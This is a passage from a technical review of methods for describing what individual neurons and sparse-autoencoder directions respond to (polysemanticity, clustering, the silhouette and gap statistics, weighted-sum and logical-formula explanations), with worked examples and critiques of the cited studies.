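Sparse autoencoders lose some of the information in a network's activations. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced DINOv2's activations with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, accuracy fell from 84.3% to as low as 77.6%. One type, JumpReLU, kept almost all the information, but its directions scored lower than the original units on both coherence and simulation. A clear description of a direction is less useful if the directions together don't reproduce what the network does.

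Directions can need several descriptions too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that responds to the word "bank" in texts about both money and rivers. In a larger sparse autoencoder, it may split into one direction for investment banks and one for river banks. So the number of descriptions a direction needs can depend on the size of the autoencoder. PRISM, the method that can give a neuron several descriptions, was also scored on directions from sparse autoencoders.

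Sometimes the obvious description of a direction has exceptions. A direction that responds to words starting with "s" may stay inactive for "short" because another direction, specific to that word, responds instead. Barez and colleagues call this "feature absorption". They also report that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the directions are the same. So a set of directions is one possible description of the layer, and other sets might describe it equally well.

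DUNE avoids some of these problems, but it divides each unit separately, so if 50 units respond partly to dogs, it may create 50 dog subunits. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing duplicates, but then the subunits would no longer add up exactly.

Dividing a unit also doesn't remove the need for several descriptions. If DUNE divides a unit into eight subunits, a full account of the unit has eight descriptions, although researchers can now test each one by switching off its subunit. In the same layer of Gemma, DUNE divided one neuron into 24 subunits. The few that Bağcı and colleagues examined had descriptions that included sports statistics, copyright notices and sounds of distress. Yet a single description of the whole neuron, "mathematical limits and infinity", scored 0.93 in a test of whether it predicted the neuron's activity on new examples. Either that test missed most of what the neuron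 does, or DUNE divided the neuron into more subunits than necessary.

There is also good reason to describe some units as they are. Many layers apply a function to each unit separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. Barez and colleagues note that individual units have a special role in such layers, and Bau and colleagues' experiment with random mixtures of AlexNet's channels is consistent with this. In other parts of a network, such as the running total to which each block of a language model adds its output, no operation singles out individual units. DUNE divided DINOv2 and Gemma units of this second kind, so it is less surprising that many were hard to describe, and the results may not carry over to units in layers that treat each one separately.

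The dog-and-car unit belongs to the first kind if the network replaces its negative values with zero. Suppose a patch contains a faint trace of a dog, which activates the muzzle and round-shape detectors at 0.3. The dog subunit's activation is 0.7 and the car subunit's is −1.7, so the total is −1 and the network passes on zero. If the patch also contains a faint trace of a car, which activates the grille detector at 0.3 and leaves the round-shape detector unchanged, the car subunit's activation rises to 0.4 and the network passes on 1.1. The dog subunit's activation is 0.7 in both cases, so we still have to describe the whole unit to predict what later layers receive.

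## Whether a unit's inputs form separate groups

Nguyen and colleagues made ten images for each unit, Sadeghi extracted eight components, and DUNE divided each unit into about eight subunits on average. The researchers' settings largely determined these numbers, so we can't treat them as counts of the different things a unit responds to. Each group of inputs may represent a separate concept, or a clustering program may have split a single concept into several groups.

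### k-means always finds k groups

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whatever the images. Suppose a unit responds to a dog's face at any angle, and we have 1,000 photographs of one dog slowly turning its head from left to right. With k = 2, we get one group in which the dog faces left and another in which it faces right. With k = 5, we get five ranges of angles. Each group looks tidy, and the output doesn't show that the photographs form an unbroken series.

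*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses k-means to sort the texts that strongly activate a unit in a language model into five groups, and a language model then describes each group. For one unit, almost all of the five descriptions mentioned units of time, which suggests that k-means had split a single concept.

A small k can cause the opposite error, merging separate groups. Nguyen and colleagues thought that a higher k might have separated the turtles, divers, whales and sharks that excited their "something underwater" unit. They also suspected that the largest of a unit's ten groups was sometimes large only because it was a shapeless mixture that k-means couldn't subdivide.

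Researchers often use the silhouette score to choose k. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and let b be its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A point's score is close to 1 if the point is much nearer to its own group than to any other, about 0 if it lies on the border between groups, and negative if it would fit better in another group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all points.

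Take three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 5, and put the first two in one group:

| Point | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | none | 4.5 | 0 |

The point at 5 is alone in its group, so it has no a, and its score is 0 by convention. The average score is 0.52 for this sensible grouping, but falls to −0.18 if we group 1 with 5 instead.

However, we can't use the score alone to decide whether the data has any groups. Calculating b requires a second group, so a search for the best score has to start at k = 2. Data without groups can also score well. If we spread thousands of points evenly along a line and cut it in half, the average score is about 0.63, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of groups. In spaces with many dimensions, distances tend to be more alike and scores are usually lower, so no fixed threshold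 works everywhere. We need to compare the score with what similar data without groups would get.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to supply such a comparison in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They studied channels in the last two stages (layer3 and layer4) of the image classifier ResNet-50. From Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, they collected the 50 patches that activated each channel most. They then used CLIP to turn each patch into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for similar images.

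They computed three raw scores for each channel:

1. **Separation (S).** They divided the embeddings into two, three, four and five groups with k-means, and kept the grouping with the highest average silhouette.
2. **Match with classes (Q).** They measured how closely the groups correspond to the classes of the photographs. The formula is Q = 2I / (H<sub>class</sub> + H<sub>group</sub>), where I is how much a patch's group reveals about its class, and each H is how evenly the patches are spread over the classes or groups. Q is 1 if groups and classes match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.
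3. **Clarity of names (D).** They averaged the embeddings in each group and compared the average with CLIP's embeddings of 1,602 phrases. A group's score is its similarity to the best phrase minus its similarity to the second-best, and D is the average over the groups.

Each score can be above zero by luck. Gupta and Kumar therefore computed it again on 20 randomised versions of the data, and converted the original score using their average μ and standard deviation σ. For S, this gives

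$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{S - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They did the same for Q and D. A raw score equal to the randomised average becomes 0.5, and one two standard deviations higher becomes 0.88. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three results, so it is high only when all three are high. A channel at chance on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125, and one two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.68.

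They then tested how well the index distinguishes real channels from randomised ones. They report this as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen randomised one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | layer4 | layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Separation only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Match with classes only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
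| Clarity of names only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 0.599 for the full index in layer4. This is probably a misprint, since the introduction says about 0.99.)

Most of the high-scoring channels in layer4 had two or three groups. Channel 1680, for example, had one group of column-like vertical structures and another of foliage and similar textures, in a ratio of about 54 to 46. Channel 1721 responded to dogs' faces and got a lower index because its groups, which differed mainly in pose, had a low D.

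D doesn't compare the groups with each other, so it is not obvious why it should be low in such a case. Suppose both groups for a dog channel have a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to the next phrase. D is then 0.05. D is also 0.05 if one group is dogs and the other is cars, and each has a similarity of 0.30 to its own name and 0.25 to the next phrase.

The rankings are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used the top 40 patches instead of the top 50, the new ranking of channels had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the old one, even though all 40 were among the original 50. When they replaced the part of CLIP that embeds the phrases, the correlation between the old and new values of D was about 0.21. We should therefore be cautious about calling any particular channel polysemantic based on its index.

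### A rotation leaves every distance the same

There is a more serious problem with the calibration of S. To create the randomised versions, Gupta and Kumar applied random rotations to the embeddings. But a rotation R moves all the points together, so for any two embeddings x and y,

$$\|Rx - Ry\| = \|x - y\|$$

The silhouette score depends only on distances. If we turn the line with points at 0, 1 and 5 by 90 degrees, the points are still 1, 4 and 5 apart, and the average score is still 0.52. Rotating 50 points in 512 dimensions also preserves their distances. A rotated version must therefore get the same S as the original, apart from differences in where k-means starts, whether the patches form two distinct groups or none.

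If the calibration works as described, Ŝ should therefore be about 0.5 for every channel, and so should the AUC for separation alone. But Gupta and Kumar report 1.000 for layer4. They attribute this to rotation destroying the geometric structure, although elsewhere they correctly note that rotation preserves distances. Their program may not have done what the paper describes. Either way, we can't use the result to estimate how much separation would arise by chance.

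Gupta and Kumar calibrated Q soundly by shuffling the patches' group labels, which shows how well the groups would match the classes if the two were unrelated. But a Q above chance doesn't show that a channel responds to several concepts. Photographs from the same class tend to look alike, so groups of similar-looking photographs will usually match the classes better than shuffled groups do. If k-means divides the patches for a dog channel into golden retrievers and poodles, Q will be far above chance, even though the channel responds to one concept.

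### What to compare the groups with

A better comparison would use data that we know to have only one group. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed a method of this kind, called the gap statistic. Let W<sub>k</sub> be a measure of how spread out the points are within their groups when there are k groups, and let W<sub>k</sub>\* be the same quantity for reference data without separate groups. The gap is

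$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \log W_k^{*} \;-\; \log W_k$$

where the average is over many reference datasets. A large gap means that the real groups are tighter than k-means would produce from shapeless data. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012), which applies the method to astronomy, describes two common ways to generate the reference data. One spreads points evenly over the range of each measurement. The other spreads them evenly over a box that follows the directions in which the real data vary most. The researcher then chooses the smallest k for which

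$$\text{Gap}(k) \geq \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$$

where s<sub>k+1</sub> allows for random variation among the reference datasets. This search starts at k = 1, so "one group" is a possible answer.

W is the sum of squared distances from the points to their groups' centres. If the points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half reduces W to a quarter of its original value. The same happens in the reference data, so the gap doesn't grow and the method returns one group. If half of the points are instead in the first tenth of the line and the other half in the last tenth, splitting them into those two groups reduces W to less than 1/200 of its original value. The gap grows a lot, and the method returns two groups.

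*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) mentions reports that the Gap statistic tends to find too many groups, and a suggestion to use bell-shaped reference data instead of evenly spread points. For the Polysemanticity Index, we could draw 50 points from a single cloud with about the same overall shape as a channel's embeddings, run the same search over two to five groups, and keep the best silhouette. Repeating this several hundred times would show how high S gets without any real groups.

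Even this comparison might be too easy to pass. Photographs of dogs' faces may form separate groups because there are few dogs halfway between a retriever and a poodle. A second comparison should use 50 patches of dogs' faces chosen without using any channel's activations. If a channel's patches are no more clearly separated than these, their separation is not evidence that the channel responds to more than one concept.

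The same comparison would help with language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in the fifth layer of a Llama model. The text segments that activated it formed clear groups, one of which consisted of irregular strings of letters. The paper used HDBSCAN, as DUNE does, and took the groups as evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. The neuron may be polysemantic, but segments on assorted topics would probably form groups even if no neuron had selected them.

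### Swapping one patch for another

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the groups matter to the network. They chose ten layer4 channels with a high index, took images that activated them, and replaced the patch where the activation was highest.

| Replacement | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same group | +0.15 |
| Patch from another of the channel's groups | Decrease |
| Patch from an unrelated channel | Decrease |
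| Patch from the same group, pasted elsewhere in the image | About 0 |
| Change to another part of the image | No comparable increase |

The increase of 0.15 is relative to the channel's typical range of activation, and it differed significantly from the result of every control. This result is better evidence than the index, because the groups came from CLIP's embeddings but the test measured ResNet-50's response. It suggests that the groups differ in ways that affect the channel.

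However, the decrease for patches from another group is puzzling if each group stimulates the channel on its own. Those patches are also among the 50 that activated the channel most, so a channel that responds to either kind should still respond strongly after the swap. The response may fall because a channel in a late layer takes input from a large part of the image, and a car front pasted among fur and ears is unlike anything that normally activates it. But then a channel that responds only to dogs' faces might show the same decrease, since a face in profile also fits badly on a dog facing the camera.

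Pasting patches from each group onto a plain background and measuring the activation would be more informative. If both kinds excite the channel strongly by themselves, both belong in its description. Intermediate images could help decide whether they are one concept or two. A channel for dogs' faces, for example, should respond to every angle between the front and the side. We should run the same tests on channels with a low index, because ten high-scoring channels alone can't show whether the index picks out anything unusual.

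### Different datasets, different concepts

The number of groups also depends on which inputs we show to the network. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this when they examined the last layer of the language model BERT. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in several collections of text:

- In questions from the website Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
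- In a collection of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event.
- In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Anyone who used only one of these collections might conclude that the neuron has a single, clear meaning, even though they would find three meanings if they used all three collections.

Other neurons also showed different patterns in different collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total, and asked two people to look for a pattern in each set of ten top-activating sentences. Both people found one for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of ten random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

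They also tested random directions, and both people found patterns for 82% of those. So the patterns can't be evidence that training gave individual neurons special meanings. In AlexNet, by contrast, channels matched far more concepts than random mixtures did. The difference may be due to the kind of layer, since BERT's last-layer outputs come from a running total.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The four collections occupy largely separate regions of BERT's embedding space, so the furthest sentences in a given direction differ between collections. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten furthest sentences in any direction are often neighbours with something in common. Finally, people see patterns too readily. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets, and another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

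We therefore can't treat 2.5 as the number of sources that stimulate a typical neuron. Choosing different collections, or merging them, could change the number. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap. If we merged two such collections, the new top ten would all come from one of them, and the pattern from the other would no longer appear.

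Separate groups of inputs may also reflect a single quantity. Suppose a unit measures how tall things are. The photographs that activate it most would show giraffes if we used pictures from a zoo, and skyscrapers if we used pictures from a city. With both sets we might find two groups, but "height" describes the unit better than "giraffes or skyscrapers" and would also predict its response to a lighthouse.

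Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some consistency across datasets, although *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) takes their study to show that none of the concepts found in individual datasets reflects what a neuron encodes. They divided the sentences in each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in a single dataset and 1.9% in all four. That 1.9% is a small share, but by chance we would expect about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four.

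They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For neuron 221, we could take sentences about the meaning of songs from a source other than Quora and compare their activations with those of other sentences from that source. Counting groups again in a second dataset would not be enough, because a kind of input can activate a unit well above average without reaching its top ten. The Polysemanticity Index needs the same kind of check, since all of its patches came from Tiny-ImageNet.

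### Do later layers have more facets or fewer?

If researchers could count a unit's sources reliably, they should agree on whether units in later layers have more of them. They don't:

| Study | Network | What it measured | Result in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | CaffeNet | How different a unit's images look | More varied |
| Sadeghi | VGG16 | How many classes its top 100 images come from | Fewer classes |
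| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50 | Polysemanticity Index | Higher |
| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | Four language-model setups | How dissimilar five descriptions of a unit are | No consistent trend |

Nguyen's group and Sadeghi may both be right, because a unit's images can look varied and still come from one class, as the bell pepper unit's do. Nguyen's group also describes the units in CaffeNet's final layer as purer than those in the two layers before it, because each final-layer unit's facets are different forms of one concept. Sadeghi's trend doesn't hold for every unit, since the most multi-faceted units scored about the same in every layer.

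Gupta and Kumar's result is the opposite of Sadeghi's, which is harder to explain because both used the classes of the top images. The difference may come from Q. If a channel's 50 patches come from 50 different classes, shuffling the group labels doesn't change Q, so the calibrated value is exactly 0.5, the level of chance. Sadeghi's measure would give these patches the highest possible score. If instead 25 patches show golden retrievers and 25 show poodles, and k-means separates them, Q is 1 and stays very close to 1 after calibration, but Sadeghi's measure would give a score near zero.

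A unit whose images come from many classes therefore looks more multi-faceted by Sadeghi's measure but less polysemantic by Gupta and Kumar's. Gupta and Kumar report that the top channels in layer3 respond to textures and simple patterns that occur in many classes, while those in layer4 respond to objects and parts such as dogs' faces, car wheels and birds' wings. That difference could raise the index in layer4 even if the number of concepts per channel stayed the same. The median channel in layer4 scored higher than three-quarters of those in layer3, but this gap may have little to do with polysemanticity.

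The language-model result rests on only about 20 units from each of three layers per model, some neurons and some directions from sparse autoencoders. The measure avoids one problem with k-means, because five similar descriptions count as a sign of one concept. But it depends on the quality of the descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the five descriptions of a neuron were often about as different as descriptions picked at random. Its neurons may respond to many unrelated things, or the descriptions may be poor.

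Each of the four studies used a different network, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from the measures. Someone could find out for the image classifiers by computing all three image-based measures for the same units in one network.

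## Whether the strongest responses are enough to describe

Even a perfect count of the groups among a unit's top-activating inputs leaves out every input that activates it less. Most of the methods so far use very few inputs. MILAN uses 15 images per unit, Sadeghi uses 100, and Nguyen and colleagues use the top 1,000 of 50,000. Ten images from that top 2% may show more facets than one does, but they don't cover the other 98%. Many of those other images activate the unit weakly, and the network passes weak activations to the next layer just as it does strong ones.

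### How much of a unit's effect comes from the top

Oikarinen and Weng measured this in the image classifier ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded, for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of how wrong or unsure its predictions are). The average of the two changes is the channel's impact on that photograph, I(x). They then ranked the photographs by the channel's activation and calculated how much of the total impact came from the top fraction β:

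$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every photograph mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Photographs included | All layers | First layer | Last stage (layer4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 12% | 39% |
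| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 55% | 85% |

Strong responses matter more than weak ones. Averaged over all layers, a photograph in a neuron's top 100 has 7.6 times the impact of a typical photograph. But there are so few of these photographs that together they account for very little of the total impact.

The measurement may exaggerate the importance of the rest, though. The formula adds up absolute values, so small changes that help on one photograph and hurt on another accumulate instead of cancelling. Zero may also be an unusual value for a channel. If its average activation is close to 1 on nearly every photograph, setting it to zero will disturb the network every time, even though the photographs don't differ in a way a description could capture. Setting the channel to its average instead would avoid this. So the table is good evidence that we can't reproduce a channel's effect from its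 top 100 photographs, but weaker evidence that the remaining responses have a meaning we could put into words.

The strongest responses are clearly not enough to describe some neurons. Channel 136 in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the strongest responses found the snow but missed the dogs. Channel 140, by contrast, responds to different kinds of birds at different levels of activation, so "birds" describes most of its range.

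### A weighted sum of concepts

To cover the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

Here P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, w is the concept's weight, and s(x) is the predicted activation. If a unit's description is "8 × snow + 2 × dog", an image that certainly shows a dog and has a 10% chance of showing snow gets a prediction of 2.8.

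They choose the concepts and weights in four steps:

1. Estimate how likely each concept is to be present in each photograph. One version of the method uses the dataset's own labels. The other uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and a list of about 8,400 concepts.
2. On 70% of the photographs, find the weights that make the squared prediction errors small, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
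3. Build a short list from the concepts with the highest weights, adding whichever one helps most and refitting the weights each time. Stop at ten concepts, or when no candidate raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02 on another 10% of the photographs.
4. Score the finished description on the remaining 20%, which is 10,000 photographs.

The average list has 4.7 concepts for channels in the last stage of ResNet-50, but 1.8 for neurons in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). The method can therefore return a single concept when one is enough, unlike Sadeghi's, which uses eight components.

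The final step gives the simulation score, the correlation between the real activations and those that a model predicts from the description alone:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \frac{(s(x)-\mu_s)(f(x)-\mu_f)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_f}$$

where μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation and N is the number of photographs. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are no help. Oikarinen and Weng adapted the idea from Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2, and Bağcı and colleagues later used a similar score for DUNE's subunits.

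An invented unit similar to channel 136 shows why the weights matter. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, one is of snow and activates the unit at 8, twelve are of dogs and each activate it at 2, and the others don't activate it.

| Description | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Snow | 0.77 |
| Dogs | 0.61 |
| Snow or dogs | 0.82 |
| 8 × snow + 2 × dogs | 1.00 |

The label "snow" gives the wrong prediction for twelve of the thirteen photographs that activate the unit, yet it scores higher than "dogs" because correlation gives extra weight to large activations. Listing both concepts helps a little, but the plain list predicts the same activation for snow and for dogs, while the weighted sum predicts both activations correctly.

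Here are the average scores for real units near the end of four networks. Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect each give a unit a single description. CLIP-Dissect picks that description by using CLIP to compare concepts with the unit's top 100 images.

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
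| ResNet-18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The weighted sums scored about twice as high as the best single description, but part of this advantage comes from the predicting model. Feldhus and Kopf point out that when an opaque model makes the predictions, a high score may reflect how well that model matches patterns more than the quality of the description. Here a second, larger SigLIP model made the predictions, and it may have matched images to concepts in much the same way as the first. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the larger model with a CLIP model, the SigLIP version's score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.19 to 0.17, so the weighted sum still had a large lead.

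Even the best descriptions leave out most of what the units do. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced ResNet-50's real activations with the predicted ones, one channel at a time, and measured how much the network's loss changed. On average, the change was only 7% smaller than when they replaced the channel's activation with its mean. With the best single-concept method, it was 2% smaller. They suspect that much of the shortfall is because many neurons don't have a simple description.

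### Logical formulas

The idea of combining concepts is older than linear explanations. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection so that a unit's label could be a formula built from "and", "or" and "not". They kept Network Dissection's threshold for images, so their formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

They also kept its overlap score, intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a unit is highly active at 100 positions in a set of images. Water covers 400 positions, including 80 of the active ones. The union is then 100 + 400 − 80 = 420, and the score is 80 / 420 = 0.19. If 150 of the water positions are blue and only five of those are active, excluding blue water costs little overlap and removes a lot of area:

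| Formula | Area covered | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 400 | 80 | 420 | 0.19 |
| Water and not blue | 250 | 75 | 275 | 0.27 |
| (Water and not blue) or boat | 260 | 80 | 280 | 0.29 |

There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas started with the ten best single concepts, extended each with every other concept, kept the ten best results, and repeated the last two steps.

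Mu and Andreas applied this to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. For unit 483, "water" scored 0.14, "water or river" 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" 0.16. These improvements are tiny, but there is better evidence for "not blue". The unit contributes to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas edited a photograph of a swimming hole to make the water blue, the network classified it as "grotto" instead, and so did some other networks. They made such edits by hand for a few chosen units, so the edits don't show how often a formula is right.

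Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for a single concept to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas brought little further improvement.

A unit with a long formula may respond to only one concept. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. The other 69% seemed to respond to a meaningful combination. One of these units had the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape", and all three objects have vertical rails. The dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the search had to list objects that have them. Network Dissection labelled another unit "bullring", while the longer formula listed tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds. For both units, the formula helped a person find a better single description.

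### A formula for each band of activation

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied the same search to weaker responses. They used k-means to divide each unit's nonzero activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and found a formula of three concepts for each. A unit's full description can therefore contain 15 concepts.

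Their main results are for the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The table calls a band "unspecialised" if its formula is no more specific than those from untrained networks, such as "black or blue or grey". The last column shows how often masking the activations in that band changed the network's prediction.

| Band | Average IoU | Unspecialised | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
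| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The weakest band has the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. This can happen because large regions overlap by chance. If a list of colours applies to half of all positions and a band covers an unrelated half, they share a quarter of the positions and together cover three-quarters, so the IoU is 0.33. So we can't compare IoU across bands without allowing for their size.

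The comparison with untrained networks is a very useful check, and Sadeghi's components lacked one like it. The comparison suggests that the weakest responses usually carry no recognisable concept, or at least none in the dataset's list. Yet masking them changed almost 10% of predictions, so a unit's weakest activations can affect the output even if they aren't worth describing.

Bands 3 and 4 are better evidence that weaker activations are worth describing. Their formulas were almost never unspecialised, and masking these bands changed about as many predictions as masking band 2 or band 5. However, masking only the top 0.5% of activations, the part that Mu and Andreas described, also changed 12.9% of predictions. Each strong activation therefore seems to matter much more than each weaker one, as Oikarinen and Weng found.

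In some units, the lower activation bands contained more general versions of the same concept. One unit responded to streets in every band, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. In other units the bands seemed unrelated, and one unit's formulas included windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected all five bands in 128 units and judged about 85% of the units polysemantic, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the highest activations alone.

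That increase doesn't mean that most units detect several things. A unit counted as having one meaning only if the labels in all five bands were related, which is a much stricter test than relating the labels in one band. La Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that judging whether labels are related is subjective. They found that weaker activations often lie around the object that causes the stronger ones. If a unit responds to towers, its activation may fade at the tower's edges, so the formula for a lower band may include "sky". We could test whether the unit responds to sky itself by showing the network a sky without a tower.

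The bands are also somewhat arbitrary, since k-means would return five for any unit. With 10 or 15 bands, less than about 30% of the labels were new, so five is probably enough for this method.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports, among other measures, how much of a unit's activity in a given range falls inside the labelled region, which shows whether a formula accounts for most of that range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applies the idea of activation ranges to language models. In one test on GPT-2, completely masking selected neurons lowered accuracy on one class of emotional text by 2.9 percentage points and on the other classes by 7.4. Masking only a range of those neurons' activations lowered accuracy on the other classes by 0.4 points. This smaller side effect is not much of an advantage, though, because the masking hardly affected the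 class itself, where accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

### Do longer descriptions only fit better because they are longer?

A sceptic can say that longer descriptions were bound to do better. On the images used to choose it, the best formula with ten concepts can't score lower than the best formula with one, because a longer formula can simply repeat a concept, as in "water or water". With over 1,000 concepts to choose from at every step, the search will often find one that overlaps with a few active positions by chance. La Rosa and colleagues themselves warn that adding length can raise IoU artificially. Mu and Andreas report a 68% increase in the same score that their search maximised, so we can't tell how much of it would remain on new images.

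Scoring descriptions on images that played no part in choosing them can expose concepts that fit only by accident, because such concepts should make predictions on new images worse or leave them unchanged. Oikarinen and Weng held back 20% of their photographs for this. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later compared one-concept and several-concept versions of the same methods. The figures below, including some from the 2024 study, are simulation scores on ImageNet photographs. The formulas in the first row came from a different dataset, Broden. INVERT builds logical formulas from ImageNet's class names.

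| Method | ResNet-50, one concept | ResNet-50, several | ViT-B/16, one concept | ViT-B/16, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, extended to formulas | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Weighted sum, labels | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The sceptic's objection fails for the weighted sums. The extra concepts raised ResNet-50's score by more than half, which is far too much to be an accident of the photographs used for fitting. The gain was smaller for ViT-B/16, where the descriptions averaged about two concepts.

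The objection is stronger against logical formulas. Extending Network Dissection's labels to three concepts barely improved the predictions, and INVERT's longer formulas did worse than single concepts on ViT-B/16. La Rosa and colleagues' method scored 0.15 for ResNet-50 with 15 concepts, only slightly more than Mu and Andreas's formulas. With one concept per band, it scored 0.10, less than Network Dissection's single label. But Broden lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish, so the low scores may be due as much to the vocabulary as to the formulas.

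A single concept chosen to fit the whole range of responses scored 0.24 for ResNet-50, higher than any description based on Broden. Some of the apparent advantage of using several concepts may therefore come from fitting weak responses as well as strong ones, or from choosing from a better list of concepts.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested single-concept descriptions with human raters. Earlier studies had mostly asked people whether a description matched a unit's top images. In this study, raters marked which images contained the concept, and the researchers used the answers to estimate the correlation over all 50,000 photographs. Having three people check every photograph would have cost about $600 per description. The researchers cut this to $0.72 by using two raters and showing them 90 images, mostly ones where the unit was active and the concept was likely to be present. They then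 corrected for this uneven selection.

The raters made mistakes about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one of 1,000 photographs shows a lizard, that error rate would produce about 130 false sightings. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with an estimate of how likely the concept was to be present. One version took this estimate from SigLIP, and the other used the same estimate for every image.

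The researchers compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The one-concept version of the weighted sum had the highest average correlation, 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three, including two that use large language models to write detailed descriptions, averaged about 0.12. They think the language models' descriptions were often too specific because they came from the top images alone. The weighted sum was the only method that fitted the whole range of activations.

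This supports paying attention to weak responses, but not conclusively. The researchers were testing a method that two of them had developed, and they used the same photographs that most of the descriptions came from. Without SigLIP's estimates, the weighted sum led the next best method on ResNet-50 by only 0.18 to 0.16, which could be due to chance. Since all five methods gave each neuron a single concept, the ratings are evidence about which responses a description should fit, not about how many concepts it should contain.

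## Whether several descriptions predict a unit's activity better than one

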